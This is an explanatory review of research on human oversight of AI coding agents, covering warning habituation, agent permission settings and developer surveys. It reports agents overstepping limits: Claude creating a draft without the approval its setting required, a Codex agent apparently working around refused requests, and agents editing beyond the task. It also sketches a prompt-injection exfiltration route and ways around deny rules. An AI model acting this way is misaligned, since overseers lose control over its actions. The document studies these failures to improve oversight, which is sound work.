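Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure habituation to warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell dramatically after the second exposure to a warning, and fell further after that. The researchers also designed a polymorphic warning, which keeps changing its appearance, and the response to it declined much less. Brain-imaging studies are usually small (Anderson's group scanned 25 people for another study, *From Warning to Wallpaper*), and a weaker visual response doesn't by itself show that anyone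 makes a worse decision.

Later work filled some of that gap. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people through a five-day working week and found that the pattern held. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found that attention partly recovered between working days, when people had a break from the warnings. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Adherence dropped substantially over the three weeks, but it dropped much more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and was still high for them at the end. For permission prompts this is better evidence than the scans, because it concerns what people did on their own phones over weeks.

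Habituation may also spread from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell reported an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording, and button labels that made the choice sound voluntary, lowered acceptance. Their explanation is that people have to accept licence agreements to use software, and this had trained them to accept anything similar. If they are right, years of clicking "OK" on similar boxes may have trained developers to accept an agent's permission prompts before they see the first one.

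*Do Users Read License Agreements?*, by Sauro, quotes a passage reporting that more than half the users in that experiment took less than eight seconds. Sauro's own logs from about 2,500 software installations show a median of six seconds on the licence page, which is too short to read a licence. But Sauro also notes that reading it would achieve little, since the only alternative to accepting is to give up the software. Clicking quickly may therefore be sensible, and it doesn't show how the same person would treat a request they could usefully refuse.

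### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013 many security specialists had concluded that users ignore warnings more or less regardless of content. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this with records from two browsers, Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Their data cover 25.4 million warnings that appeared in ordinary browsing, on the computers of people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The *clickthrough rate* is the share of warnings that the user bypassed to reach the page:

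| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of people who turned back is close to the share of real threats that users avoided. That share was between 77% and 93%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users ignore all warnings.

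The SSL figures are harder to interpret, for the same reason that approval rates are. A misconfigured but harmless site triggers the same warning as an attack, and an earlier study found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. Chrome's 70.2% could mean that people were ignoring danger, or that many recognised a false alarm.

Even the two browsers' clickthrough rates are hard to compare directly, because Firefox normally remembered an exception once the user had made it, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. That person has a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for two agents would differ in the same way if only one of them saved "don't ask again" rules.

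The records also contain signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, had a clickthrough rate of 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. People also clicked through it faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt measured clicks and times, so they couldn't observe attention directly, but the pattern fits the results of Anderson and Vance's experiments.

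Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though bypassing them took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. They suggest that people make a single decision about a warning, after which another click changes little. Hardly anyone looked for further explanation, and users pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Text in the main warning seems to have had more effect. Clickthrough rates varied a lot with the type of error in Chrome, which named the error in the main warning, but varied little in Firefox, which left it for a later dialog.

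Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Design can also push people towards consenting. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a default button on a cookie dialog agreed to more uses of their data than a control group, and were less able to recall what they had chosen.

Browser records suggest that technically skilled people are, if anything, less careful about security warnings. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users bypassed 8.9%. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so better defences don't explain the difference. However, Linux users bypassed Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did, and an operating system is only a rough indicator of skill. The Firefox result is still some evidence against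 assuming that developers will be good overseers because they understand computers.

The study also suggests that laboratory experiments can exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's SSL warning, compared with 33% in the field. Changes in the wording may explain part of the difference. But in one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, which used a different browser, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People seem to take more risks with things that aren't theirs, so an experiment on a borrowed machine with invented files may make overseers look more careless than they are.

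### Beliefs about where protection lies

Wash's American interviewees used folk models to justify ignoring security advice. Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012) repeated the study in Germany for *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security*. They sorted the answers into eleven models, eight of them similar to Wash's, so the models don't seem to be specific to one group of interviewees. Wash also argued that gaps in these models help explain why *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, are so hard to eliminate.

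Private browsing is a closer parallel to a sandbox, because it's a real protection with a limited scope. It stops the browser from keeping a session's history, cookies and temporary files on the user's computer. *Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested what people think it does. Each of the 460 participants read one of 13 explanations of private browsing, 12 from real browsers and one as a control, then answered questions about what would happen in 20 browsing situations.

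Many participants in Wu and colleagues' study believed that private browsing protected them well beyond their own computer. According to The Register (2018), 56.3% thought Google wouldn't save their searches to their account history if they logged in while in private mode. Another 40.2% thought private mode would stop a website from tracking their location, and 27.1% thought it gave better protection against malware. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested, and people who had read certain explanations were more likely to be wrong about tracking by internet providers, employers and governments. Science News' *Private web browsing doesn’t mean no one is watching* cites Opera's assurance that "your secrets are safe" as an example of a vague promise.

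The study measured beliefs, not what people would then do in private mode. But the word "sandbox" could mislead in the same way, because it suggests that everything the agent does happens inside, while the exceptions are in the documentation.

User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, shows how a prompt can hide the purpose of the safeguard behind it. Most people knew it as a box that asked for approval before a program changed the system. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes the goal as getting more people to run Windows as standard users, without an administrator's powers. A standard account limits the damage a program can do even if nobody reads the prompts. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) found that all 45 participants used administrator accounts, and that most didn't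 know the benefits of an account with fewer powers. They saw the prompts but didn't have the stronger protection of a standard account. A developer who approves an agent's actions one by one, while the agent holds a full set of production credentials, is in much the same position.

### Misuse, disuse and the work left to people

Warning studies mostly concern a single decision. An older line of research, on aircraft and industrial plants, looks at people who work alongside an automatic system for hours. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call relying on automation more than it merits *misuse* and neglecting useful automation *disuse*, which are roughly the behaviours that overtrust and undertrust lead to. Frequent false alarms are a well-known cause of disuse, since people learn to ignore an alarm or switch it off. A developer who turns on bypass mode after approving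 200 harmless prompts has stopped using the prompts for that reason, and may now be relying on the agent more than it deserves.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also loses practice at the routine work, and then has to step in when the situation is unusual and skill matters most. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which fits this description rather well.

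Bainbridge's paper is an argument from experience with process control, and Parasuraman and Riley's is a review. Neither gives a figure that would apply to a coding agent, but both describe a problem that a better-worded prompt wouldn't solve.

### What carries over to agents

The encouraging browser results probably carry over least to agent permission prompts. A malware warning is nearly always right and fairly rare. In Akhawe and Felt's data, a copy of Chrome that showed any malware warnings showed about three of them over five weeks. A user who turns back usually loses access to one page. A permission prompt may appear many times an hour, mostly for harmless actions, and refusing it holds up work the user wants done. It also usually describes an action without labeling it dangerous. In all these respects it's closer to the Android permission list, or to an SSL warning with many false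 alarms.

But an agent's requests also differ from anything in the older studies. The agent writes each request afresh, so the text keeps changing, which might slow habituation as the polymorphic warnings did. However, the box and its buttons look the same every time, and the polymorphic experiments varied how a warning looked, not what it was about. People might also habituate to a type of request. Someone who has approved thirty test commands might approve the next one without noticing that it ends with an instruction to delete a folder.

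A request may also be a long command, whereas an Android permission was a short phrase. Developers can read code, so they should not be expected to do as badly as Android users did on the quiz. But as with "make clean", the text may not show what the command does, which may depend on a script that the agent wrote an hour ago. Developers may therefore need to remember what the agent did earlier to judge a request, whereas Android permissions did not require users to remember what an app had done.

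A phishing warning concerns a stranger's website, but an agent's request comes from software that the user chose, gave a task and may have watched get things right all day. Android users chose their apps too, which may have made them less suspicious, although Felt and colleagues didn't study motivation. On this point, research on automation is a better guide than research on warnings, because it deals with systems that are usually right.

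The older studies still support some predictions about agents. The evidence is fairly direct for the predictions about habituation and self-reports, but the prediction about expertise is based mainly on what Linux users did in a browser.

1. As similar requests repeat, overseers will decide faster and their catch rate will fall, with some recovery after a night's break. A catch rate that was as high at the 200th prompt as at the fifth would count against this.
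2. Overseers will report more reading and refusing than observers or logs record, especially in answer to general questions. Questions about one recent request should produce smaller exaggerations.
3. Overseers will be worse at identifying what an agent can't do than what it can, and will credit sandboxes with protection outside their scope. A short explanation in the product will correct only some of these errors.
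4. Technical experience won't reliably raise the catch rate, and experienced users may approve more readily than beginners.
5. Overseers will catch more dangerous requests when prompts are rare and name a specific danger in the main text. Adding another confirmation click will make little difference.
6. People who take over after a long uneventful run will judge a request less well than people who have followed the agent's work throughout.

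## Inspections of agent products: what the interface says and what the software does

People in the older studies often misread warnings and permissions, but the software generally worked as described. For example, an Android app without the text-message permission couldn't send texts. Agent products are less dependable. A developer can read a setting correctly and still be wrong about its effect because the software does something else. Researchers have to examine the products as well as their users to find such cases.

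Researchers can inspect an agent product with a *walkthrough*, in which they use it as a customer would and compare each setting with its effect. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner walked through five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They started each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus to see which permissions it offered. Then they granted a few permissions, giving chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and desktop agents access to a local folder. They asked each agent to do something the settings should allow, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request in a fresh session under each of the other settings. Finally they withdrew the permission, checked whether the menus showed the change, and tried the task again.

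Most customers probably never try that last step, although a simple version of the test takes only a few minutes. UT Austin's course assigns one as homework. Students ask Codex to write a file outside the folders it may change, refuse the approval prompt, and check that no file was created.

### From a setting to a limit

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. Eight came from peer-reviewed papers, twelve from preprints and one from an open-source project. The researchers classified each system by how it handles three steps. Suppose a user wants an agent never to email customer records outside the company:

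- *Specification* is how the user expresses the policy. The user might write it as a sentence, pick "Blocked" from a menu, or write a formal rule. Six of the 21 systems accept ordinary language and five offer a fixed set of options. Another five give the user no way to state a policy and predict one from the context.
- *Derivation* is how the system turns the user's input into its internal policy. It can use a formal rule unchanged, but a model may have to translate a sentence into a rule.
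- *Enforcement* is how the system detects a violation while the agent runs. Ordinary code could compare the recipient's address with the company's domain, a second model could judge the message, or a prompt could leave the decision to the user.

Any of these steps can introduce an error. The model that translates the sentence might produce a rule that blocks attachments but not records pasted into the message. The user normally sees only the specification, which would look the same whether or not the translation was right.

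Twelve of the proposals reduce the work of writing policies, eleven give their policies a formal basis, and twelve enforce policies *deterministically*, without relying on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner found none that fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

The commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds but relied much more on prompts. Four of the five left decisions to the user at least some of the time, compared with three of the 21 proposals. Approval during a task was also common in the larger group of 21 production systems that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen used it, 14 let people specify policies, and 16 let them configure the agent's scope.

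### What five commercial agents did

The most troubling result came from the Claude chatbot, which users can link to outside services such as Gmail through a *connector*. For each permission, users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking for approval. The browser's log contained the request to create the draft, tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

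A draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for one. But a user who selects "Needs approval" presumably doesn't want a request for a task to count as approval. They might want to check the recipient, or worry that an instruction in somebody else's email could influence the agent. The researchers found no way to turn off the silent approvals without withdrawing access to the tool entirely.

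Michael and Roesner conclude that a model was reviewing actions in the user's place. This seems likely, but the log shows only that the software didn't require approval, not what made that decision. Claude's explanation is weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason for an action even if it has no information about what the software around it did. Because the product is closed, a walkthrough can't establish why the approval prompt didn't appear.

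In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them, contrary to a warning in the app. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were the operating system's own controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app. Someone who allowed deletions to tidy a folder one afternoon could reopen that session weeks later to ask a harmless question, and the agent would still be able to delete files.

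ChatGPT handled permissions differently in its two modes. In chat mode, every action covered by a permission needed the user's approval, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they found no permissions to set. ChatGPT opened Gmail in agent mode without asking, although the same access required permission in chat mode. A user who expected agent mode to ask before opening email, as chat mode did, would be wrong.

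Codex had a clearly labelled setting for its automated reviewer, which was off by default. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the reviewer handle shell commands while reviewing email actions themselves. The control was crude, but a user who read the setting would know what it did.

In one case the hidden check was stricter than the user wanted. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. Refusing is safer than silently approving, but Michael and Roesner think that in both cases frequent prompts tend to make the user appear to be in control while a model makes some of the decisions.

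### The permission selected and the permission in effect

Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, surveys 18 commercial web agents. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the survey distinguishes the "interaction-level" authorisation that a user selects from the broader "system-level" authorisation that takes effect. Zhang and Wang also found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for revoking access. Their survey makes it less likely that Michael and Roesner happened to pick five unusual products, although the two samples may overlap.

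Even when every setting works, a connector that the user has set to read-only can have broader access to the outside service. Hartherz's *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, tells users to block the tools that write or delete, but it also notes that logging in sets up a connection with full permissions. Only Claude's own settings then prevent writing and deleting, because the outside service has granted permission for both.

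Software can also undo settings of this kind. Future AGI's *Choose connector tools*, the documentation for a different product, warns that each time the software refreshes its list of tools, it enables all of them, replacing the user's restrictions. Logging in again can trigger a refresh, so a delete tool that a user switched off could come back on without the user touching the setting. The number beside the list wouldn't show the change, because it counts every tool the software has discovered, whether or not it is enabled.

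Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, tested browsing agents on mock websites that asked for consent to tracking cookies. They point out that an agent may answer such a dialog itself, giving the website consent on behalf of a user who didn't know there was a decision to make.

### What has changed since the walkthroughs

Michael and Roesner's paper records no reply from Anthropic, but the company's help pages have changed. In early November 2026, Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* listed the same three options the researchers had tested. By early December, Anthropic had added a pointer to instructions for making Claude "always ask before using a connector tool" in chat and Cowork. The addition may be a response to the finding. It also suggests that "Needs approval" doesn't guarantee a prompt by itself, since the extra instructions would otherwise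 be unnecessary. Someone would have to repeat the walkthrough to find out whether the silent approvals have stopped.

Anthropic has also made automated review a visible mode in more of its products. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser agent: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a Cowork session. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that auto mode was on by default in Claude Science, wherever it was available. Users can now at least see that a model is doing the reviewing. But the older "Needs approval" label has become harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on a separate setting. Hartherz notes that a tool with this label counts as allowed in auto mode.

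The new names aren't entirely accurate either. According to Anthropic, "Manually approve" means that Claude asks before each action. But in the older side panel, the user approves a plan and Claude carries it out independently, checking back only for sensitive actions or changes to the plan. In its guide, Anthropic describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as changing permission settings. The first name could lead to overtrust and the second to undertrust, though undertrust is much less dangerous here.

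The browser extension lets users revoke a website's permission in its settings, but that doesn't show whether Cowork users can now withdraw access to a folder.

MacStories reports that the browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work separates logging in from the model's activity and checks the login page for signs of phishing. These measures help protect passwords, but they don't by themselves let users choose what the agent may do after they have logged in. The findings about ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex's reviewer may be out of date, since both products change quickly.

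### Mistakes that interfaces invite

UT Austin's slides present students with three claims and ask which one they would defend:

- A rule that denies one delete command protects all of a user's files from deletion.
- Users are safer when an agent asks them for permission more often.
- A newly installed agent already runs in a sandbox that keeps it inside the project.

The slides treat all three beliefs as misunderstandings, but each is understandable. The word "deny" beside a delete command looks like a ban on deleting, although the agent could put the same command inside a script. A prompt looks like protection because it interrupts the work and requires a decision. The belief about the sandbox is true of Codex, and an ordinary terminal window doesn't show that Claude Code is different.

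Another slide shows how a file path can mislead even an attentive reader. The path "/repo/exports/latest" seems to be inside the project folder "/repo", but "latest" may be a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another location, in this case a payroll folder outside the project. Someone who approves the request based on the displayed path then gives access to the payroll folder.

The same setting can also provide different protection on different computers. Codex uses one set of policies everywhere, but the operating system enforces them, and UT Austin describes one of the Windows versions as a weaker fallback for locked-down machines.

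The teacher's slides list these mistakes without frequencies, so they don't show how common each one is. An instructor may choose a mistake because it teaches something useful, even if few students make it. The slides may also be out of date. They present a simple command that prints a file's contents as a way around a rule against reading the file, but that command may well be among the file commands that Claude Code's rules now cover.

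### Whether to blame the user

Companies that build connectors for Claude describe its approval step in incompatible ways, even though they have a commercial reason to get it right. Mistakes about "Needs approval" therefore can't be explained just by people not reading the instructions. Ryze AI tells customers to choose "Needs approval" for tools that make changes, so that Claude asks first. Rentman, whose connector has 55 tools, writes that Claude must stop and explicitly ask for approval before using a tool with the equivalent setting. Spendesk writes that approval generally happens once for the whole connector, after which all its tools become available. These are only three examples, and the pages may describe different versions.

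The label could also have been clearer. The chat setting that Michael and Roesner tested seems to have put two behaviours under one name. Anthropic's platform for developers names them separately, as "always ask" and "auto", and under "auto" the server evaluates each call before it runs.

Accurate information often fails to help. Most of the browser explanations in the private-browsing study left people's misconceptions in place, and Anthropic's documentation states plainly that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Better wording would therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected. But overlooking a fact is different from being misinformed by the product. A fair test is whether someone who carefully read everything on the screen could have predicted what the software would do. Codex's setting for automated review passes this test. "Needs approval" and Cowork's warning about old sessions failed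 it when Michael and Roesner tested them, and teaching users what those words mean would only have made them more confident in a false belief. The deny rule falls in between, since its text is accurate but only someone who knows the shell would realise how little it covers.

It is easier to say who is at fault for a misleading setting than how much harm it does. Michael and Roesner tested the software but didn't study its customers, so their results don't show how many people rely on such a setting. Many users may never open the connector settings, and others may notice the missing prompt the first time and adjust. Michael and Roesner reproduced a silent approval at least three times, but that doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use, especially when a model may be making the decision.

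The result can also depend on whose account the tester uses. On Enterprise plans, an employee's role can set stricter limits than the organisation's general setting, and Anthropic warns that owners or administrators who test with their own accounts may not see what those employees see. An organisation checking what its agents can do should therefore run the walkthrough from an ordinary employee's account.

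## Interviews and surveys: what developers say they understand

Inspecting a product can show that a setting is misleading, but researchers have to ask users what they believe it does. In the fullest study so far, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned the answers into a questionnaire that 115 practitioners completed. Twelve of the interviewees used Claude Code, and 14 used an AI assistant every day. Most of the questionnaire's options came from the interviews, so its percentages show what share of respondents recognised an interviewee's habit or belief in themselves.

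### Understanding what is visible

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% said they partially understood, and one person claimed no understanding. The interviewees were much less sure, and almost half described partial understanding or none. One said they understood the agent's output and "only observable things". Another knew some machine learning principles but not what the code editor was doing "under the hood".

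Part of the difference probably comes from the method. A survey respondent can tick "full understanding" without justifying it, whereas someone who says it to an interviewer may have to explain how the agent works. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly and note that people usually overestimate their understanding of a topic.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt the 73.0%, because 62.6% of the same respondents said they doubted that agents were doing what the agents claimed. Those figures are 84 and 72 people out of 115, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. The two can be consistent, since a developer can know how a harness passes on tool calls and still distrust an agent's report that it has run the tests. One respondent wrote something close to this. But "full understanding" evidently doesn't mean being able to tell what the agent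 is doing at a given moment.

Practitioners mostly learn what an agent did by checking afterwards. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, and 39.1% used another tool or a second agent. These checks are good for finding mistakes in code, but they show very little about containment, because a safeguard leaves no trace until it blocks something. If an agent has stayed inside the project folder for a month, its changes look the same whether a sandbox kept it there or it never tried to leave.

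### Reading, skimming and approving

Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered questions about permission requests. The shares below add up to more than 100% because respondents could select more than one description.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
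| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. These accounts fit the research on habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt as it becomes familiar, but interviews can't distinguish this from a reasonable judgement that earlier requests were harmless.

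People described themselves more favorably when the question was more general. Asked about their attention to permissions overall, 75 people (70.1%) said they paid close attention, but only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Felt and colleagues found a similar pattern among Android users, who reported refusing apps more often than they could give examples of doing so.

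In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible for someone who can't read everything, but it works only if the danger is visible at a glance. For example, "make clean" typically deletes files, but a developer skimming the request might not notice that.

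Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests. Still, the result suggests that publicising accidents may not be enough to make overseers read the prompts.

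### Oversight before, during and after the work

Permission prompts are only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted their work into four forms:

- *A priori control* means setting limits and giving standing instructions before the agent starts.
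- *Co-planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and breaking the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's logs and reasoning, and stepping in when something goes wrong.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result, for example by reading the changed code or running tests.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions, as the researchers acknowledge.

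Containment belongs mainly to a priori control, a category that includes both enforced and unenforced limits. One participant kept a deny list of things the agent should never delete. Another called the repository's instruction file "the most important asset" and was always improving it. The harness enforces the deny list but not the instruction file. Grouping them makes sense in a study of how people work, since both set limits in advance. But a developer who groups them this way when deciding what is safe will trust the instruction file too much.

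Some people seem to think of permissions as instructions. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It reports that users understood the permission model as an instruction set, and quotes one who described a configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". That user may have been accurately describing a set-up in which nothing was enforced. Another user listed the missing protections precisely, including sandbox mode and tool deny lists. These quotations show that both kinds of understanding exist, but not how common either is.

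Other developers had paid little attention to the settings. One of the 17 interviewees used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". Another used an agent that a different team had installed. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. They may have been right, since someone who has never looked at the settings doesn't know whether a sandbox is running.

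Dhanorkar and colleagues found that real-time monitoring was rare. Most participants never set out to read the agent's reasoning, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They relied on reviewing the result, and to save time they used four rules of thumb:

1. If the plan was good, the work probably followed it.
2. If the tests pass, the code is correct.
3. A quick look is enough to reveal problems.
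4. In an unfamiliar area, it's reasonable to trust the agent.

One participant looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what the agent did in between. This can be reasonable for code, which is still there to inspect, but it's much less reasonable for actions. A review at the end won't bring back deleted photos, and the changed files won't show that the agent sent a password to an outside address.

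The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests more active supervision: 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, although 40.2% also said they let agents run with little monitoring. Developers can step in when something looks wrong without watching all the time, so the two studies may reflect much the same behaviour. But they also differ in timing and participants. Twelve of the 17 developers in the earlier study worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and all 17 were describing the agents of mid-2025. Agents now often work for much longer at a stretch, which makes it harder to rely on a quick check at the end.

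### Beliefs about boundaries

The 82.2% who were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment weren't necessarily working in one, because the question covered only what would make them more willing. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, says that most users of such agents run no sandbox, though it describes the evidence as anecdotal. If that is even roughly right, many developers either can't use the isolation they say would reassure them, or think they have it when they don't. The survey can't distinguish between these two cases.

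Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sound way to prevent damage, because an agent that can only read can't delete a folder or overwrite a file, but it protects secrets much less well. Suppose an agent has read-only access to a project and can also fetch web pages. An attacker could use a prompt injection in one of those pages to get the agent to look up a password in the project and then open a web address containing that password. The attacker would then have the password, even though neither step changed anything on the laptop.

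In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. Together with the responses on read-only access, this means that at least 64 of the 107 respondents favoured read-only access but ruled out access to sensitive data. They need a way to separate sensitive files from the rest, and a permission prompt may not provide it. In manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the project folder without asking, so a developer who would refuse access to a sensitive file there might not be asked.

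One interviewee took a simpler approach and used an agent only for material they had decided beforehand was safe to share. An OpenClaw user in Ma and colleagues' collection ran the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their own files. Both methods work even if nobody reads the prompts. They also address a worry raised in the interviews about where a hosted model's provider sends or stores what the agent reads. A sandbox on the developer's laptop can't resolve that worry, because the agent normally has to send the provider whatever the model needs to process.

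### What a refusal means

One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. The developer refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

The agent may have found the bug by reading files it was already allowed to read, in which case it respected the refusals. Or it may have got the forbidden result by another route that needed no approval. Either way, the developer saw only that the agent had stopped asking, and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits they had set. The researchers had only the developer's recollection, so they couldn't tell either.

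The case is confusing because "no" means different things for the harness, the agent and the developer. The harness blocks only that one tool call. The agent treats the refusal as an obstacle and still has its task, so it will often look for another way. The developer might have meant "not this command", "not this file", "not this whole approach", or "stop and talk to me", but a dialog with two buttons doesn't record which.

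In an example from Salerno and colleagues, a refusal covers only one password file, so the agent could look for the password elsewhere without breaking a rule. But ending the task after every refusal would be a poor solution, since developers often want the agent to find another route. A developer who refuses access to real customer records would probably be pleased if the agent made up test records instead.

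Approvals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. Neither agent necessarily crossed a permission boundary, but both used their access to do more than the developer wanted.

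A record of what the agent ran would have settled the Codex case for someone with the time to read it. In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent activity information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. A log doesn't stop an agent from acting, but it would let a developer check whether the agent had respected a refusal.

### When caution is undertrust

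In the same survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant administrator powers (the "sudo" command), 23.4% would never allow deletion, and 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time. One interviewee wouldn't let an agent change any settings.

Such a limit is undertrust only if a working safeguard already prevents the harm the person has in mind and they lose something by refusing. Refusing administrator powers is usually clearly reasonable, because a command with those powers can change almost anything on the machine, perhaps including the safeguards, and ordinary programming seldom needs them. Refusing access to a production system is reasonable for similar reasons, especially if the agent would use an account that can delete data.

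Refusing to let agents use Git is harder to judge. A rule on GitHub's servers already protects the default branch from GitHub's coding agent, so keeping that agent away from Git adds no protection for the branch. But the rule doesn't stop an agent on a laptop from running Git commands that discard uncommitted work. Someone who uses both kinds of agent may find one strict rule easier to remember than a separate, accurate rule for each. It would be stricter than necessary for GitHub's agent, but the person would only have to make a few commits by hand.

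Whether to let an agent delete files depends on whether the files can be recovered. The interviewee whose refusals Codex seemed to have worked around also once had an agent in a confined environment ask to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. Refusing took a second, and the developer would have had to be extremely sure of the confinement to say yes. This developer also kept backups, used Git, and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. That's sensible for a few important files, but it's mostly wasted effort for hundreds of temporary files in a project with a full history.

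Caution is also reasonable when a person can't verify the safeguard. Michael and Roesner found that a "Needs approval" setting didn't always produce a request for approval, and a developer who had run into something like that would have good reason to distrust other labels too. The way to fix this kind of undertrust is to give users a test they can run, such as the file-writing exercise in UT Austin's course.

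Users who choose to be asked each time rely on their own attention instead of a rule, even though this seems like the most cautious choice. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people without a software background set standing rules for a simulated assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Before setting the rules, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" about an action outside the assigned task but then set a rule that made the assistant ask them about it. When asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those 56 cases.

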